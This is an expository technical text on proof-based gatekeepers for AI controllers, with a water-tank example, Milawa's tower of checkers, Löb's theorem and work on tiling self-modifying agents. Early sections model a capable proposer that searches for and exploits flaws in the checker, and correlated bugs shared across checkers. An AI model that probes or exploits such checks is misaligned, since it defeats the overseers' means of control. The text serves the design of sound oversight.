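
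A shared mistake would also undermine the calculation. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the world model's limit on demand is wrong in a way that makes both the controller and the checker fail. The bound then rises to

1/1,000 + 999/1,000 × 1/100,000 ≈ 1/990

Almost all the remaining risk now comes from the world model, and further work on the checker would hardly reduce it.

The 1% figure also needs evidence. It might be reasonable for a frozen checker of a few hundred lines that has a machine-checked proof and has survived years of attempts to break it. It would have been far too low for Lean's kernel in July 2026, which turned out to have several flaws.

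### When the proposer looks for the flaw

The independence assumption is reasonable for a controller that makes mistakes by accident, because its mistakes have nothing to do with the checker's code. It fails for a proposer that searches for a flaw and then designs its proposals to exploit it. Let q be the probability that the proposer finds and exploits a flaw if there is one. The bound becomes

P(a dangerous proposal gets through) ≤ q × 1/100

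For a very capable proposer, q could be close to 1, so the risk could be close to 1%, which is 1,000 times the earlier figure. The controller's good test record no longer helps, because the 1 in 1,000 figure was for accidents. Limiting the number of proposals helps only a little if the proposer has its own copy of the checker and can search in private.

A second checker should help more. If each checker has a 1% chance of being flawed, and these chances are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. But if the checkers share part of their design, or both programmers misread the same description of the logic, a flaw in the first makes a flaw in the second more likely. If it raises the second checker's chance of being flawed from 1% to 20%, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 500, only five times lower than the chance that a single checker is flawed. The false Collatz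 proof exploited unrelated bugs in two checkers, but it needed both bugs to succeed, and an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected it.

The operator can also use capable AI models to look for flaws in the checker before the proposer does. This works best if the checker no longer changes, since each new feature may add flaws that earlier searches could not have found. But finding no flaws is only weak evidence that the checker is correct if the proposer is more capable than the models that searched.

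Anyone who repairs a flaw in the checker should run the repaired version on every certificate the old one accepted, which is possible only if the gate has kept those certificates. The simple controller should take over the tank until the learned controller's certificate has passed the repaired checker.

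## Letting a small checker approve a stronger checker

A checker that never changes is easier to trust, but it may be slow, or need certificates too long for anyone to produce. The developers of the eBPF verifier responded to complaints like these by adding code, which everyone who ran the verifier then had to trust. Milawa, the theorem prover whose kernel and runtime Davis and Myreen verified, also became much more powerful, but people still need to trust only the small program it started with. Milawa has eleven proof checkers, called levels. Level 1 accepts only the most basic steps of logic. Each later level accepts more powerful steps, and the kernel installs it only after the level below has accepted a proof about it.

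### Fidelity

That proof has to establish fidelity: whatever the new checker accepts also has a proof that Level 1 would accept. Suppose the tank's checker accepts only tables that list an inflow for each of the 91 levels from 10 to 100, and tests two inequalities for every entry. The developer offers a faster checker for rules such as "add 4 below 50, and 2 from 50 upwards". It first confirms that the rule covers every level. Then, for each range of levels with a constant inflow u, it tests only the lowest level a and the highest level b:

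a + u − 4 ≥ 10 and b + u − 2 ≤ 100

The rule has two ranges, so this takes four comparisons instead of 182. Checking the ends is enough because every level in a range lies between a and b, so if both ends pass, every level does. Whenever the new checker accepts a rule, the old one would have accepted the full table. Once someone has proved this, nobody needs to write out the table.

The fidelity proof can be correct even when both checkers are wrong. For example, if a burst main can draw off 6 units a step, both checkers will approve controllers that empty the tank.

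### Installing Level 2

Milawa's kernel keeps lists of definitions, axioms and theorems, along with the name of the program that currently checks proofs. At first that program is Level 1. As Davis describes it, Level 2 takes over in four steps.

1. The user submits definitions, which include the Level 1 and Level 2 checkers written as functions in Milawa's own logic. The kernel demands a proof that each recursive function always finishes, and then also compiles the function as a program. A definition of Level 1 must match the kernel's own code exactly, so nobody can prove things about a doctored copy.

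2. The user submits theorems with their proofs, and Level 1 checks every proof. The last theorem is the fidelity claim:

   for every x, if Level 2 accepts x as a proof, then there is a p that Level 1 accepts as a proof of the same statement.

3. The user submits the command SWITCH with the name of the new checker. The kernel writes out the fidelity claim for that name itself and looks for exactly that formula among the theorems it has accepted. If the formula is missing, the kernel reports an error.

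4. If the formula is there, the kernel changes one variable, the name of the program that checks proofs. Everything else stays as it was, including the axioms, the earlier theorems and the code that processes commands.

The proof in the second step shows how to expand each new kind of inference into old ones. For example, Level 2 can go directly from "A or B" to "B or A". Level 1 needs two inferences: it starts from "not A, or A", which is always true, then combines this with "A or B" by a rule called cut to get "B or A". Davis wrote a function that builds these two inferences, and proved that Level 1 always accepts the result and that the result ends in the right statement. Each of Level 2's 26 new rules has a function of this kind. Together the functions could turn any Level 2 proof into a Level 1 proof, and because they have been proved to work, nobody has to run them.

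Even simple rules can save many steps. One rule that moves brackets replaces eight Level 1 steps, and a more complicated version replaces 126. But Davis had seriously doubted whether a Level 1 proof of Level 2's fidelity would be small enough to build. The proof and its groundwork took 421 definitions and 4,188 theorems, and filled 1.7 gigabytes.

### How Level 11 helped to justify itself

Level 11 is a theorem prover. One of its proof steps can split a problem into cases, simplify each case using earlier theorems, and apply other tactics. Davis needed a tool of about this power to find the fidelity proofs, because writing them by hand in primitive steps was infeasible. So Davis searched for them with Level 11's own tactics before Milawa's kernel had accepted any proof about those tactics. This was not circular, because the tactics only proposed proofs, and a lower level would have rejected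 any invalid one.

Davis first worked out the argument in ACL2, an older prover that Milawa imitates. The ACL2 version had about 2,700 definitions and 11,600 lemmas, but it served only as a sketch, and the final evidence does not depend on ACL2. For each tactic, Davis wrote a fast version that gives only the result and a slow version that also writes out the primitive steps. Given the factorial of 5, for example, the fast version returns 120, and the slow one returns a proof that the factorial of 5 equals 120. The fidelity argument needed the slow versions to show that a Level 1 proof always exists. Davis also used them to write out the proofs that Milawa had found.

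Davis had them write a Level 10 proof that Level 11 is faithful, a Level 9 proof about Level 10, and so on down to a Level 1 proof about Level 2. In principle, they could have written a single Level 1 proof about Level 11, but it would have been far too large for Davis's computers. To change the level of the output, Davis replaced the functions that write the steps. For example, the function that turns "A or B" into "B or A" originally wrote two Level 1 steps, and its replacement wrote a single Level 2 step. The kernel then checked the proofs from the bottom up, switching to each new level as soon as it had accepted that level's fidelity claim.

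In Milawa, every fidelity claim refers to Level 1, whichever level checks the claim's proof, so the standard cannot drift as one checker replaces another. If Level 1 is sound and the machine works, the tenth replacement is as reliable as the first, whereas errors accumulate in a chain of AI judges that are each right 99% of the time.

### What each level costs and saves

Davis measured the size of proofs by counting conses, the ordered pairs from which Lisp programs build data. The times below come from an Apple laptop. "Rewriting" means using an earlier theorem to replace an expression with an equal one. It is conditional if the theorem applies only in some circumstances.

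| Level | What it adds | Proofs needed to install it (billions of pairs) | Time to check them (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Simple propositional rules | 18.5 | 98 |
| 3 | Rules about equality and basic functions | 8.0 | 104 |
| 4 | Groundwork for later levels | 19.1 | 173 |
| 5 | Reasoning from assumed equalities | 9.3 | 174 |
| 6 | The core of case splitting | 3.3 | 68 |
| 7 | Complete case splitting | 0.9 | 31 |
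| 8 | Detailed records of rewriting | 6.8 | 208 |
| 9 | Unconditional rewriting as one step | 1.5 | 81 |
| 10 | Conditional rewriting as one step | 60.6 | 121 |
| 11 | All remaining tactics | 2.7 | 83 |

The whole sequence contains about 131 billion pairs, but so many are repeats that the files take up only 8.4 gigabytes. The laptop checked everything in 19 hours. A slower Lisp system on a server took 13 days, and the verified Lisp system Davis and Myreen later built took five days. Some of the systems Davis tried crashed or ran out of memory, but none rejected a proof.

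The size of a proof depended heavily on how Davis stated the claim. Early attempts to verify case splitting for Level 6 exceeded 10 billion pairs, and one reached 78 billion. The statement distinguished several cases that every later step had to handle again. When Davis hid these cases inside a definition, the proof shrank to 0.76 billion pairs. Someone whose certificate is too large for a gatekeeper should therefore try restating the claim before asking for a stronger checker.

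Davis built proofs of the same two lemmas at every level to show what the levels save. The first lemma concerns a rule for chaining "if and only if" statements, and the second the tactic that evaluates expressions such as factorials. Sizes are in millions of pairs and times in seconds.

| Level | First lemma: size | First lemma: checking time | Second lemma: size | Second lemma: checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
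| 1 | 3,681 | 11,440 | Out of memory | – |
| 2 | 441 | 2,968 | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 3 | 234 | 914 | 4,310 | 5,323 |
| 4 | 62 | 433 | 1,117 | 2,816 |
| 5 | 53 | 408 | 1,049 | 3,120 |
| 6 | 38 | 342 | 426 | 2,737 |
| 7 | 36 | 332 | 222 | 1,874 |
| 8 | 76 | 50 | 171 | 1,430 |
| 9 | 76 | 50 | 129 | 440 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 12.8 | 58 | 457 |
| 11 | 0.8 | 12.6 | 27 | 163 |

Checking the first lemma took over three hours at Level 1 and 13 seconds at Level 11. The gains are uneven because a new level helps only with proofs that use its new steps. A larger proof can also be quicker to check, as happened with the first lemma at Level 8.

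At Level 11, checking the first lemma takes about as long as finding its proof, which took Milawa 12.3 seconds. A Level 11 proof mostly records which tactics to apply, so the checker has to run them again. The checker now does work that the certificate used to spell out, and it is no longer small. People don't need to read its code because the fidelity proof covers it.

### Shorter proofs but no new theorems

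*Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving* (Harrison, 1995) distinguishes two ways to use reasoning about a logic's own proofs. One is to add an axiom stating that the logic is consistent, which makes new theorems provable, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The other is to prove that a faster procedure accepts only statements that already have proofs in the logic. This makes proofs shorter but adds no theorems.

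Milawa's levels are of the second kind, so if a statement has no Level 1 proof, no later level can accept it. For a gatekeeper this is mostly an advantage, because a replacement checker can't approve anything that the original would have refused however good the evidence. It also means that the kernel can never install a checker that relies on a stronger axiom, even a true one. (Löb's theorem, which limits when a logic can prove that its own proofs are reliable, does not get in the way, because the fidelity claim compares two checkers and never says that what they accept is true.)

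When the kernel relies on a fidelity claim, it has a proof that a Level 1 proof exists but not the Level 1 proof itself, so it must assume that the Level 1 proof really exists. Harrison explains why consistency alone would not justify this assumption. Suppose a consistent theory is given the false axiom that it contains a contradiction. The original theory can't refute this axiom, so the enlarged theory is still consistent. But the enlarged theory proves that a proof of 0 = 1 exists, and a kernel that acted on that claim would accept 0 = 1. Milawa avoids this problem because its logic is sound, as Davis and Myreen proved, so whatever it proves about the existence of proofs is true.

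Harrison also doubted that anyone needed such methods. Users of theorem provers spent most of their time thinking of proofs rather than waiting for the computer. Logicians can construct provable statements whose shortest proofs are longer than any limit they choose, but these are artificial, and nobody had found a natural example whose proof was too long for a step-by-step prover.

Milawa's second lemma looks like such an example, since its Level 1 proof did not fit into 32 gigabytes of memory. But Milawa's basic logic, a type known for long proofs, caused part of the difficulty. Davis later concluded that choosing it "seems like a mistake". Level 1 also has to keep every step of a proof, whereas provers built like HOL Light can discard steps after using them. The savings in the table therefore probably overstate what a gatekeeper with a better basic logic would gain. Its designer should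 try improving the logic before building a tower of checkers.

### Self-modification that carries proofs

Milawa's kernel lets users replace only its proof checker. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes the same discipline for systems that can change much more of themselves. Since the 1980s, researchers have built programming languages in which a running program can change the rules by which it is executed. These languages were flexible but very hard to reason about, since any part of a program might change what the other parts meant. Amin argues that this difficulty is no longer a good reason to avoid them, because a language model could write each change along with a proof that it preserves what people care about. People would then have to trust only the kernel that checks the proof.

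In Amin's main example, the rule for applying a function to its inputs is ordinary data that a program can overwrite. The gate accepts a new rule only with a proof, checked in Lean, that it is a conservative extension, which means roughly that programs that worked before still give the same results. For example, the gate accepts a rule that treats a number at the start of an expression as an instruction to multiply. The expression (2 3 4), which previously had no meaning, then gives 24, and (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The gate rejects a rule that would double every numerical result before it takes effect, because (+ 1 2) would give 6 and so no proof that the rule is a conservative extension can exist.

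The conditions that the gate enforces can also change. They are stored one level up, where any change must pass another gate. The proof-checking kernel stays fixed, so a soundness error in Lean could undermine every level.

Amin's condition requires a conservative extension, which must keep everything that already worked but may add new behaviour. Fidelity is almost the reverse, because a faithful checker may accept less than the old one but nothing new. That makes fidelity the safer rule for a gatekeeper. Suppose the tank's gate stops with an error when the sensor sends a garbled reading, and the fallback takes over. Changing the gate to approve an inflow of 0 in that case might count as a conservative extension, because the old gate gave no result there, but it could empty the tank.

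Amin offers small working examples and a research agenda, but no evidence about large systems. Open questions include how to reason about systems that keep changing and which combinations of system and gate can never work together.

### What carries over to AI successors

An AI successor could do what Level 11 did and help find the proof that justifies installing it, even if nobody trusts it yet. Developers could split a large change into smaller ones when a single proof would be too long. Each proof should refer to the original standard, as Milawa's do, so that small concessions cannot add up. The gate should write out the required claim itself, as Milawa's kernel does, because a capable proposer might otherwise prove something slightly different.

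But Davis designed Milawa's tactics so that someone could prove things about them. Davis also avoided ACL2 features that would have been hard to rebuild in Milawa, adding one only when the proofs were too difficult without it. The programming and proofs took about two and a half years, and the finished sequence contains more than six theorems for every definition. AI can now do much of this kind of work, but it is much less clear what to prove about a large neural network, which has no list of separate rules to verify one at a time.

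All eleven levels also share one logic, but an AI successor may be better because it has learned something new. Suppose ten years of records suggest that the town's demand never exceeds 3.5 units. A checker that used this limit would approve more controllers, and it might be right. But it would not be faithful to the old checker, which allows for demand of up to 4 units, so a gate that requires fidelity would have to reject it. People would have to examine the records and change the world model themselves.

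The fidelity claim is also an exact and complete statement about two programs. No one has a comparable statement of what it means for an AI system to give good advice or run a laboratory safely. A proof checker only reads a file and outputs yes or no, so nobody had to model sensors, pumps or people to show that Level 11 was acceptable.

Milawa's method is therefore better suited to upgrading the checker inside a gatekeeper than to approving the AI system that the gatekeeper controls. The tank's engineers could use it to install the checker that tests only the ends of each range, but they could not use it to determine whether the learned controller will cause pressure surges in the main.

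## Trusting a successor that acts on its own proofs

Milawa's eleventh checker was far more powerful than its first, but it still only accepted or rejected proofs that people submitted. The tank's engineers might want a successor controller that has its own theorem prover and no longer needs the gate. When it finds a proof that an inflow is safe, it sets the valve itself, and when it finds none, it does what the fallback would do. The old gate's only remaining task is to accept or reject this controller.

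If the controller's prover only tested the two inequalities for the next level, the gate could approve it easily, because a short calculation shows that any inflow that passes the test is safe. Approval becomes difficult when the controller may act on any valid proof in a general logic, which it would need to do for decisions nobody planned for, such as whether to install a new program for the pump.

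### Approving actions that nobody can predict

The gate can't check the successor's decisions one by one in advance, because it can't predict them. Researchers call reasoning about such a system Vingean reflection, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue faced a simple version of the problem. They couldn't predict its moves against Garry Kasparov, since that would have required playing as well as Deep Blue did. But they knew how it searched for moves, which gave them good reason to expect moves that helped it win.

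Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied this problem at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *New report* summarises their 2015 paper. They argue that the usual model of a rational agent, which picks the action with the highest expected utility, doesn't fit the problem because it assumes the agent can work out what follows from each option. If one option is to build a smarter successor, the consequences include everything the successor will later decide, which the agent can't fully predict. Fallenstein and Soares therefore reviewed work on agents that use formal proofs, since a proof can cover all of a successor's actions without listing them. For the tank, the gate would have to prove that for every level and every inflow, if the successor chooses that inflow, the level stays in range.

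Fallenstein, Soares and Ramana Kumar studied a design for such agents, the suggester and verifier mentioned at the start. Kumar and Fallenstein give the program in a few lines:

1. Run the suggester on the current observations and a default command. It returns a command of its own and a proof that this command is no worse than the default.
2. If the verifier finds the proof valid, carry out the suggested command.
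3. Otherwise, carry out the default.

Kumar and Fallenstein set out to build an agent of this kind in Botworld, a simulated world in which robots can construct, inspect, reprogram and destroy one another. "Safe" might mean that a certain robot survives. An ordinary command causes no special difficulty, but a robot may also propose to replace its own program with a new suggester and verifier. The proof must then show that the new robot will be safe, even though the only thing known about its future commands is that each will either be the default or come with a valid proof.

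### The Gödel machine

An earlier and more ambitious proposal, *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. Its initial code contains axioms about its hardware, its own instructions, its surroundings and the rewards it should collect. One axiom might be that the total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain input arrives. The program searches through possible rewrites and proofs until it proves that making a particular rewrite now gives a higher expected reward than leaving the code alone.

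A Gödel machine that keeps its current code also keeps searching, so a rewrite has to beat whatever the old code would have found later. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is the best available one, given its axioms and resources. As with the kernel of an LCF-style prover, the search can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule, so it can't produce an invalid step.

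A Gödel machine must pass over every improvement whose value it can't prove. People often accept improvements based on tests, which undercuts Schmidhuber's defense that where no proof exists "humans cannot do much either". Improvements that seem provable are also difficult, because the rewritten machine will normally keep a proof searcher and go on rewriting itself. A proof that the rewrite is useful therefore has to account for what later versions will do based on their own proofs.

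### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

The gate uses a logic T that is consistent, includes ordinary arithmetic, and has proofs that a computer can check. □A stands for the statement "T has a proof of A". T can express such statements because proofs are strings of symbols, which arithmetic can encode as numbers.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that T can't prove its own consistency. If T is consistent, it has no proof of a falsehood such as 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, one way to write "there is no proof of 0 = 1" is

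□(0 = 1) → 0 = 1

and this is what T can't prove. Martin Löb extended the result to all statements in 1955. Löb's theorem says that if T proves □A → A, then T proves A. So T can prove "if A has a proof, then A is true" only when it can prove A anyway.

Despite the theorem, a gate that is given a proof of A can still check the steps and accept A. But T can't in general guarantee in advance that any proof of A will lead to a true conclusion.

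The proof of Löb's theorem uses three standard facts about □:

- (a) If T proves A, then T proves □A, because T can confirm that the proof is valid.
- (b) T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B), because anyone with proofs of A → B and A can join them into a proof of B.
- (c) T proves □A → □□A, which is fact (a) stated inside T.

It also uses a sentence L that amounts to "if this sentence has a proof, then A is true". A method of Gödel's guarantees that T proves L ↔ (□L → A).

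| Step | What T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □A → A | The assumption |
| 2 | L → (□L → A) | The meaning of L |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → A) | Step 2 with facts (a) and (b) |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □A) | Step 3 with fact (b) |
| 5 | □L → □□L | Fact (c) |
| 6 | □L → □A | Steps 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □L → A | Steps 6 and 1 |
| 8 | L | Step 7 and the meaning of L |
| 9 | □L | Step 8 with fact (a) |
| 10 | A | Steps 7 and 9 |

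### Why the gate can't approve the successor

Suppose the old gate and the successor both use T, and let Safe(u) mean that an inflow of u keeps the level in range. The gate might try to approve the successor as follows.

1. From the successor's code, the gate proves that the successor chooses u only if □Safe(u). (It can treat the fallback's inflows separately.)
2. The gate needs to prove that the successor chooses u only if Safe(u).
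3. To get from one to the other without predicting which u the successor will choose, the gate needs □Safe(u) → Safe(u) for every u.
4. By Löb's theorem, T then proves Safe(u) for every u.

At a level of 12, an inflow of 0 could leave only 8 units, so that inflow is unsafe. T would still prove it safe. Since T can also calculate that it isn't, T would be inconsistent, so a consistent gate can't complete step 3. If the engineers add the missing principle as an axiom, and the successor may use that axiom too, the gate will approve anything.

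Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. An agent "tiles" if it can approve successors built like itself. The gate can't approve even a copy of its own reasoning, so the problem arises whether or not the successor is more capable. *The Self-Improvement Problem* describes the aim of this research as finding conditions under which an agent can reason about successors "without collapsing into inconsistency or conservatism".

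A gate can also approve everything without being inconsistent. Suppose the engineers try to be flexible and let the gate accept an inflow if it is safe, or if T proves that this same rule accepts it:

R(u) ↔ Safe(u) or □R(u)

The rule implies □R(u) → R(u), so by Löb's theorem T proves R(u) for every u. The gate now accepts every inflow, and no contradiction appears that might alert the engineers.

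Limiting the length of proofs avoids the problem in principle. If the successor may use only proofs of up to 100 symbols, the missing principle can be proved in T by checking every string of that length or less. If one of them proves Safe(u), T proves it too, and if none does, the principle holds trivially. This isn't practical, because with 50 different symbols there are about 8 × 10¹⁶⁹ strings, but cleverer arguments can be much shorter. Logicians don't yet fully understand how long such arguments need to be. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists a related open problem: if T has a proof of □A → A with k symbols, how long can the shortest proof of A be?

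### Successors with weaker logics

The simplest remedy gives each successor a weaker logic than its predecessor. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same principle about T₁, and so on. A gate that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that acts on proofs in T₉₉, and that successor can approve one that uses T₉₈. Löb's theorem doesn't apply because no theory has to prove its own soundness.

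After 100 replacements, the successor uses T₀ and can't approve another of the same kind. Starting with a larger number only postpones this. Even a theory that combined all the numbered ones would have to give its successor a specific number, which would then drop with each replacement.

The successors also lose mathematical power. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that may grow many new ones after each cut. The player eventually wins no matter which heads they cut. T₁ can prove this for hydras of all heights at once, while ordinary arithmetic can prove it only for each height separately. People want a successor to be more capable, but this remedy would make it use weaker mathematics than the system that approved it.

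The forum post *escaping the loebian obstacle* suggests that an agent could believe a logic is sound without making that belief part of the logic. The agent could then accept a proof from any source, including a subordinate with more computing power. A reply points out that the logic and this belief together form a new system, which can prove the old logic sound but can't prove itself sound. The reply is right, since adding the belief is the same step as going from T₀ to T₁. But one such step is enough for an agent that only delegates the search for proofs and never has to approve an agent that holds the same belief.

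### A countdown without a starting number

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for ways to avoid running out of theories. One is an endless series in which each theory includes the assumption that whatever the next one proves is true, and no theory is weaker than the one before. To block Löb's argument, the assumption in theory number n applies only if n doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. Each theory can prove that any particular n meets this condition, but not that every n does.

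The series is consistent, but its theories prove that the condition fails for some n, and therefore that standard set theory contradicts itself, which hardly any mathematician believes. A gate that used such a theory could also go wrong in practice by accepting a proof that a controller will eventually refill the tank, even though the controller first waits for a computer to find the supposed contradiction.

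Their other remedy is parametric polymorphism. They add a symbol κ, which stands for some whole number that the theory can't determine, and an axiom:

if κ > 0 and □φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1)

Whatever the theory proves about κ is true of κ − 1. The engineers then define safety as the tank staying in range for κ steps, and the successor acts only if it has a proof of this. From that proof's existence, the old gate can conclude only that the tank will stay in range for κ − 1 steps. But the handover takes one step, which the gate can check directly, so the gate reaches its own target of κ steps. The successor can later approve another system by the same argument in the same theory, so neither the theory nor the safety target weakens with each handover.

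The axiom is harmless when κ is 0 because it then has no content. If the whole theory is true with κ = n, everything it proves is true with κ = n, which is all the axiom means when κ is n + 1. So κ can be arbitrarily large, and someone reasoning outside the theory can conclude that the tank is safe for any number of steps. But it is unclear what κ is supposed to be within the theory, or what it would mean for an agent to believe such a theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered it as a technical demonstration rather than a realistic way for an agent to reason.

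### Paying with very large infinities

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar developed software for a related method called model polymorphism. They worked in HOL4, where earlier research had formalized higher-order logic within itself. Anything this inner logic proves is true in all of its models, which are the interpretations of its symbols that make its axioms true. They constructed a model in which an inner statement has the same meaning as the corresponding outer one, so if the inner logic proves that a program is safe, it is.

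By Gödel's theorem, this requires an extra assumption. Building the model requires adding to the outer logic the assumption that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an infinite size, larger than that of the whole numbers, such that taking all the subsets of a smaller set, or combining a smaller number of smaller sets, always gives a set below that size. If the usual axioms of set theory are consistent, they can't prove that such a size exists.

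One such assumption supports one step of trust, so Fallenstein and Kumar use a series of them. Let C(t) mean roughly that there are t inaccessible sizes, each larger than the last. Let Safe(t, v) mean that system v, and any updated versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. The system installs v only with a proof that C(t) → Safe(t, v) for every t. Their theorem then gives:

for every t, C(t + 1) → Safe(t, v)

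Suppose the first system has to remain safe through three updates, and assume C(3). It receives the required proof about v and installs v. With t = 2, the theorem and C(3) together imply that v is safe for the two remaining updates. Each update uses up one of the infinite sizes but also leaves one fewer update to go, so v can require the same form of proof from its own successor.

Covering any number of updates requires assuming C(t) for every t. This would follow from the existence of a still larger infinity called a Mahlo cardinal, which Fallenstein and Kumar describe as a fairly common assumption in set theory. For an operator, this is probably a smaller risk than a wrong figure for the town's water demand, but an auditor would have to accept a statement about infinite sets to trust the program.

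The amount of work is a more practical objection. Kumar and Fallenstein reported in 2017 that they had only partly proved their Botworld agent correct. Every proof from the suggester had to include a formal copy of Botworld, the robot's utility function and the machinery for model polymorphism, and their software's running time grew faster than the number of definitions. They estimated that finishing would take another four person-years, on top of the more than 25 already spent on the tools. AI could presumably do much of this faster today, but Botworld is a toy environment whose rules are known exactly.

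The method might eventually let a gate adopt a checker with stronger axioms, which Milawa can't do. To allow this, Fallenstein and Kumar suggest requiring proof that whatever the new checker accepts is true, rather than proof that it is faithful to the old checker.

### Probability instead of proof

Löb's theorem concerns statements that a theory proves, and the argument fails for an agent that only assigns probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit this observation to Stuart Armstrong. An agent can be 99% confident that its later conclusions will be right without becoming certain of everything.

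The best-known theory of this kind is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. The theory requires that, if these probabilities are used as prices for bets, no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

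Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor comes to trust its own future beliefs. Suppose it now assigns a probability of 60% to the statement that a certain controller never lets the tank run low. If it learned only that it would assign at least 95% after another year of computing, it should raise its probability to about 95% right away. This form of trust meets the requirement of Vingean reflection because the inductor doesn't have to know what it will discover in that year.

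But the theorem applies only in the long run and doesn't specify how long that is. Demski and colleagues note that the inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. An operator who has to decide now can't tell whether the long run has begun. The result also concerns the inductor's own later beliefs, whereas the gate has to judge what another machine will do. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly treats probabilistic reasoning as only a partial way around the obstacle, and aims only for approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

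### Tiling results since 2025

Demski and colleagues approach the problem through decisions instead of proofs. They say an agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't choose to modify that self when it could. They study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which means that in each situation they take the action they would have wanted to commit to beforehand. Their main theorem is that, under five assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action.

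One assumption is that an agent's reward depends on what it does, not how it thinks. Under this assumption, a robot that rewires its circuits gains nothing over one that only pretends to rewire them and then behaves as the rewired robot would. Another assumption is that each modification changes the agent's response to just one situation.

The agent must also be able to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, and someone erases its memory of the first press before the second. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for one of each. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it presses red the other time, pressing red is worth $4 on average and pressing green only $2, so it presses red and may end up with $5 instead of $10. An agent with this weakness would have a reason to modify itself, so the theorem has to exclude such cases.

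Demski and colleagues are most critical of the assumption that the agent can estimate how good its future choice will be as accurately as if it already knew the choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. An unsigned follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens the assumption. If the estimate is too low by at most ε, self-modification can look better than the alternatives by at most ε. The paper argues that this error tends to zero on average for an agent that keeps learning.

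An average that tends to zero still allows rare, very large mistakes, and letting the tank run dry even once would be a failure. In the version with the fewest assumptions about the world, the agent also has to try every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, which for the tank's controller would include adding nothing when the level is 12.

A more basic reason these theorems can't replace a gate is that they show an agent has no motive to change itself, which may also be true of an agent with harmful goals. Tiling would help preserve a safe design once people had one.

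In May 2025, James Payor published a smaller result that uses only formal proofs, an example of an agent that trusts a copy of itself to make future decisions. The agent proves that a proof of safety will exist. It doesn't go on to conclude that the copy will act safely, because Löb's theorem rules out that step. People who believe the logic is sound can draw that conclusion themselves.

Much of this work is unfinished. Demski's *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025) record an attempt to improve the theorems by letting instances of an agent communicate, an idea from Garrabrant. In *Abram Demski*, his research description for the training programme MATS, Demski says fundamental unknowns remain about how one agent can trust another.

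### Keeping one checker forever

Fallenstein and Kumar also describe a much simpler arrangement. Suppose an operating system must never overwrite a certain file, but users can replace the system with new versions. The system could require a proof that each new version is safe until the next replacement, and check that the code that handles replacements, including the proof checker, is unchanged. Someone would then have to establish only once that the checker is correct and that its logic proves only truths.

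This avoids the Löbian obstacle because the gate never has to prove that its own logic is reliable. It checks one proof at a time and acts on the conclusion. Confidence in the logic comes from people outside the system, as when Davis and Myreen used HOL4 to prove Milawa's logic sound. The tank's engineers could likewise keep their gate and have the new controller submit its proofs to it.

Every proof must still stay within the old logic and pass through the old gate, so the successor can't use a new axiom it discovers to justify anything, however convincing the axiom is. This limitation seems minor for now, because standard logics cover nearly all of ordinary mathematics and a proof that a pump program is safe is unlikely to need more. The gate will probably reject useful proposals because of its fixed world model long before it rejects any because of its fixed logic, and people can revise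 the world model without changing the logic.

The delay may matter more. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* points out that a system under such a gate can't take safe actions whose proofs are too long for the gate to accept, and must halt after each change to itself until the gate rechecks it. The tank's fallback can run in the meantime, but a system that has to respond to a cyberattack within milliseconds may have no acceptable fallback. Milawa's method can reduce the delay by installing faster checkers for the same logic.

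The gate must also be wherever the successor acts. If the successor controls a spacecraft, getting an answer from a gate on Earth may take hours. The gate is small, so engineers can put a copy on board, on hardware that the successor can't alter. Preserving trust this way is much easier than proving that a theorem prover with unlimited discretion will always be right.

The fixed checker is therefore the better choice for a gatekeeper in almost every case. The other remedies are necessary only if people want to let a successor replace the checker with one that uses a different or equally strong logic, and want a proof that this will stay safe through every later replacement.

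### If the successor doesn't reason by proof

The most obvious objection to this line of research is that real AI systems don't choose their actions by proving theorems. Fallenstein and Soares conceded in 2015 that real agents were unlikely to act entirely on formal proofs. They used proofs because they knew of no better formal model of abstract reasoning, and hoped that the lessons would carry over. They have so far been right about language models, which write code and give advice without proving that it's a good idea. Even the recent self-improving agents named after Gödel select their changes by test scores rather than proofs.

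Löb's theorem doesn't apply directly to language models, because they don't derive their statements from consistent axioms by fixed rules. Logic therefore doesn't prevent a model from declaring that its successor's reasoning is reliable. But the declaration is weak evidence, since a model with faulty reasoning might make it just as confidently. This circularity would be a problem even if Löb's theorem were false. People need evidence that doesn't depend on the reasoning in question, such as test results or proofs that a separate checker accepts.

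The obstacle does apply to the gate, which acts on proofs. An engineer who finds the gate slow may want to let a second prover act by itself, and to have the gate prove in general that this is safe. If both use the same logic, the gate can't prove this by the obvious argument. If it appears to have done so, the engineer should suspect a faulty axiom or a rule like R.

Proof may also become more important if AI systems change themselves very often, since even a very low error rate then lets some harmful changes through. But proof can help only with properties that someone has managed to specify.

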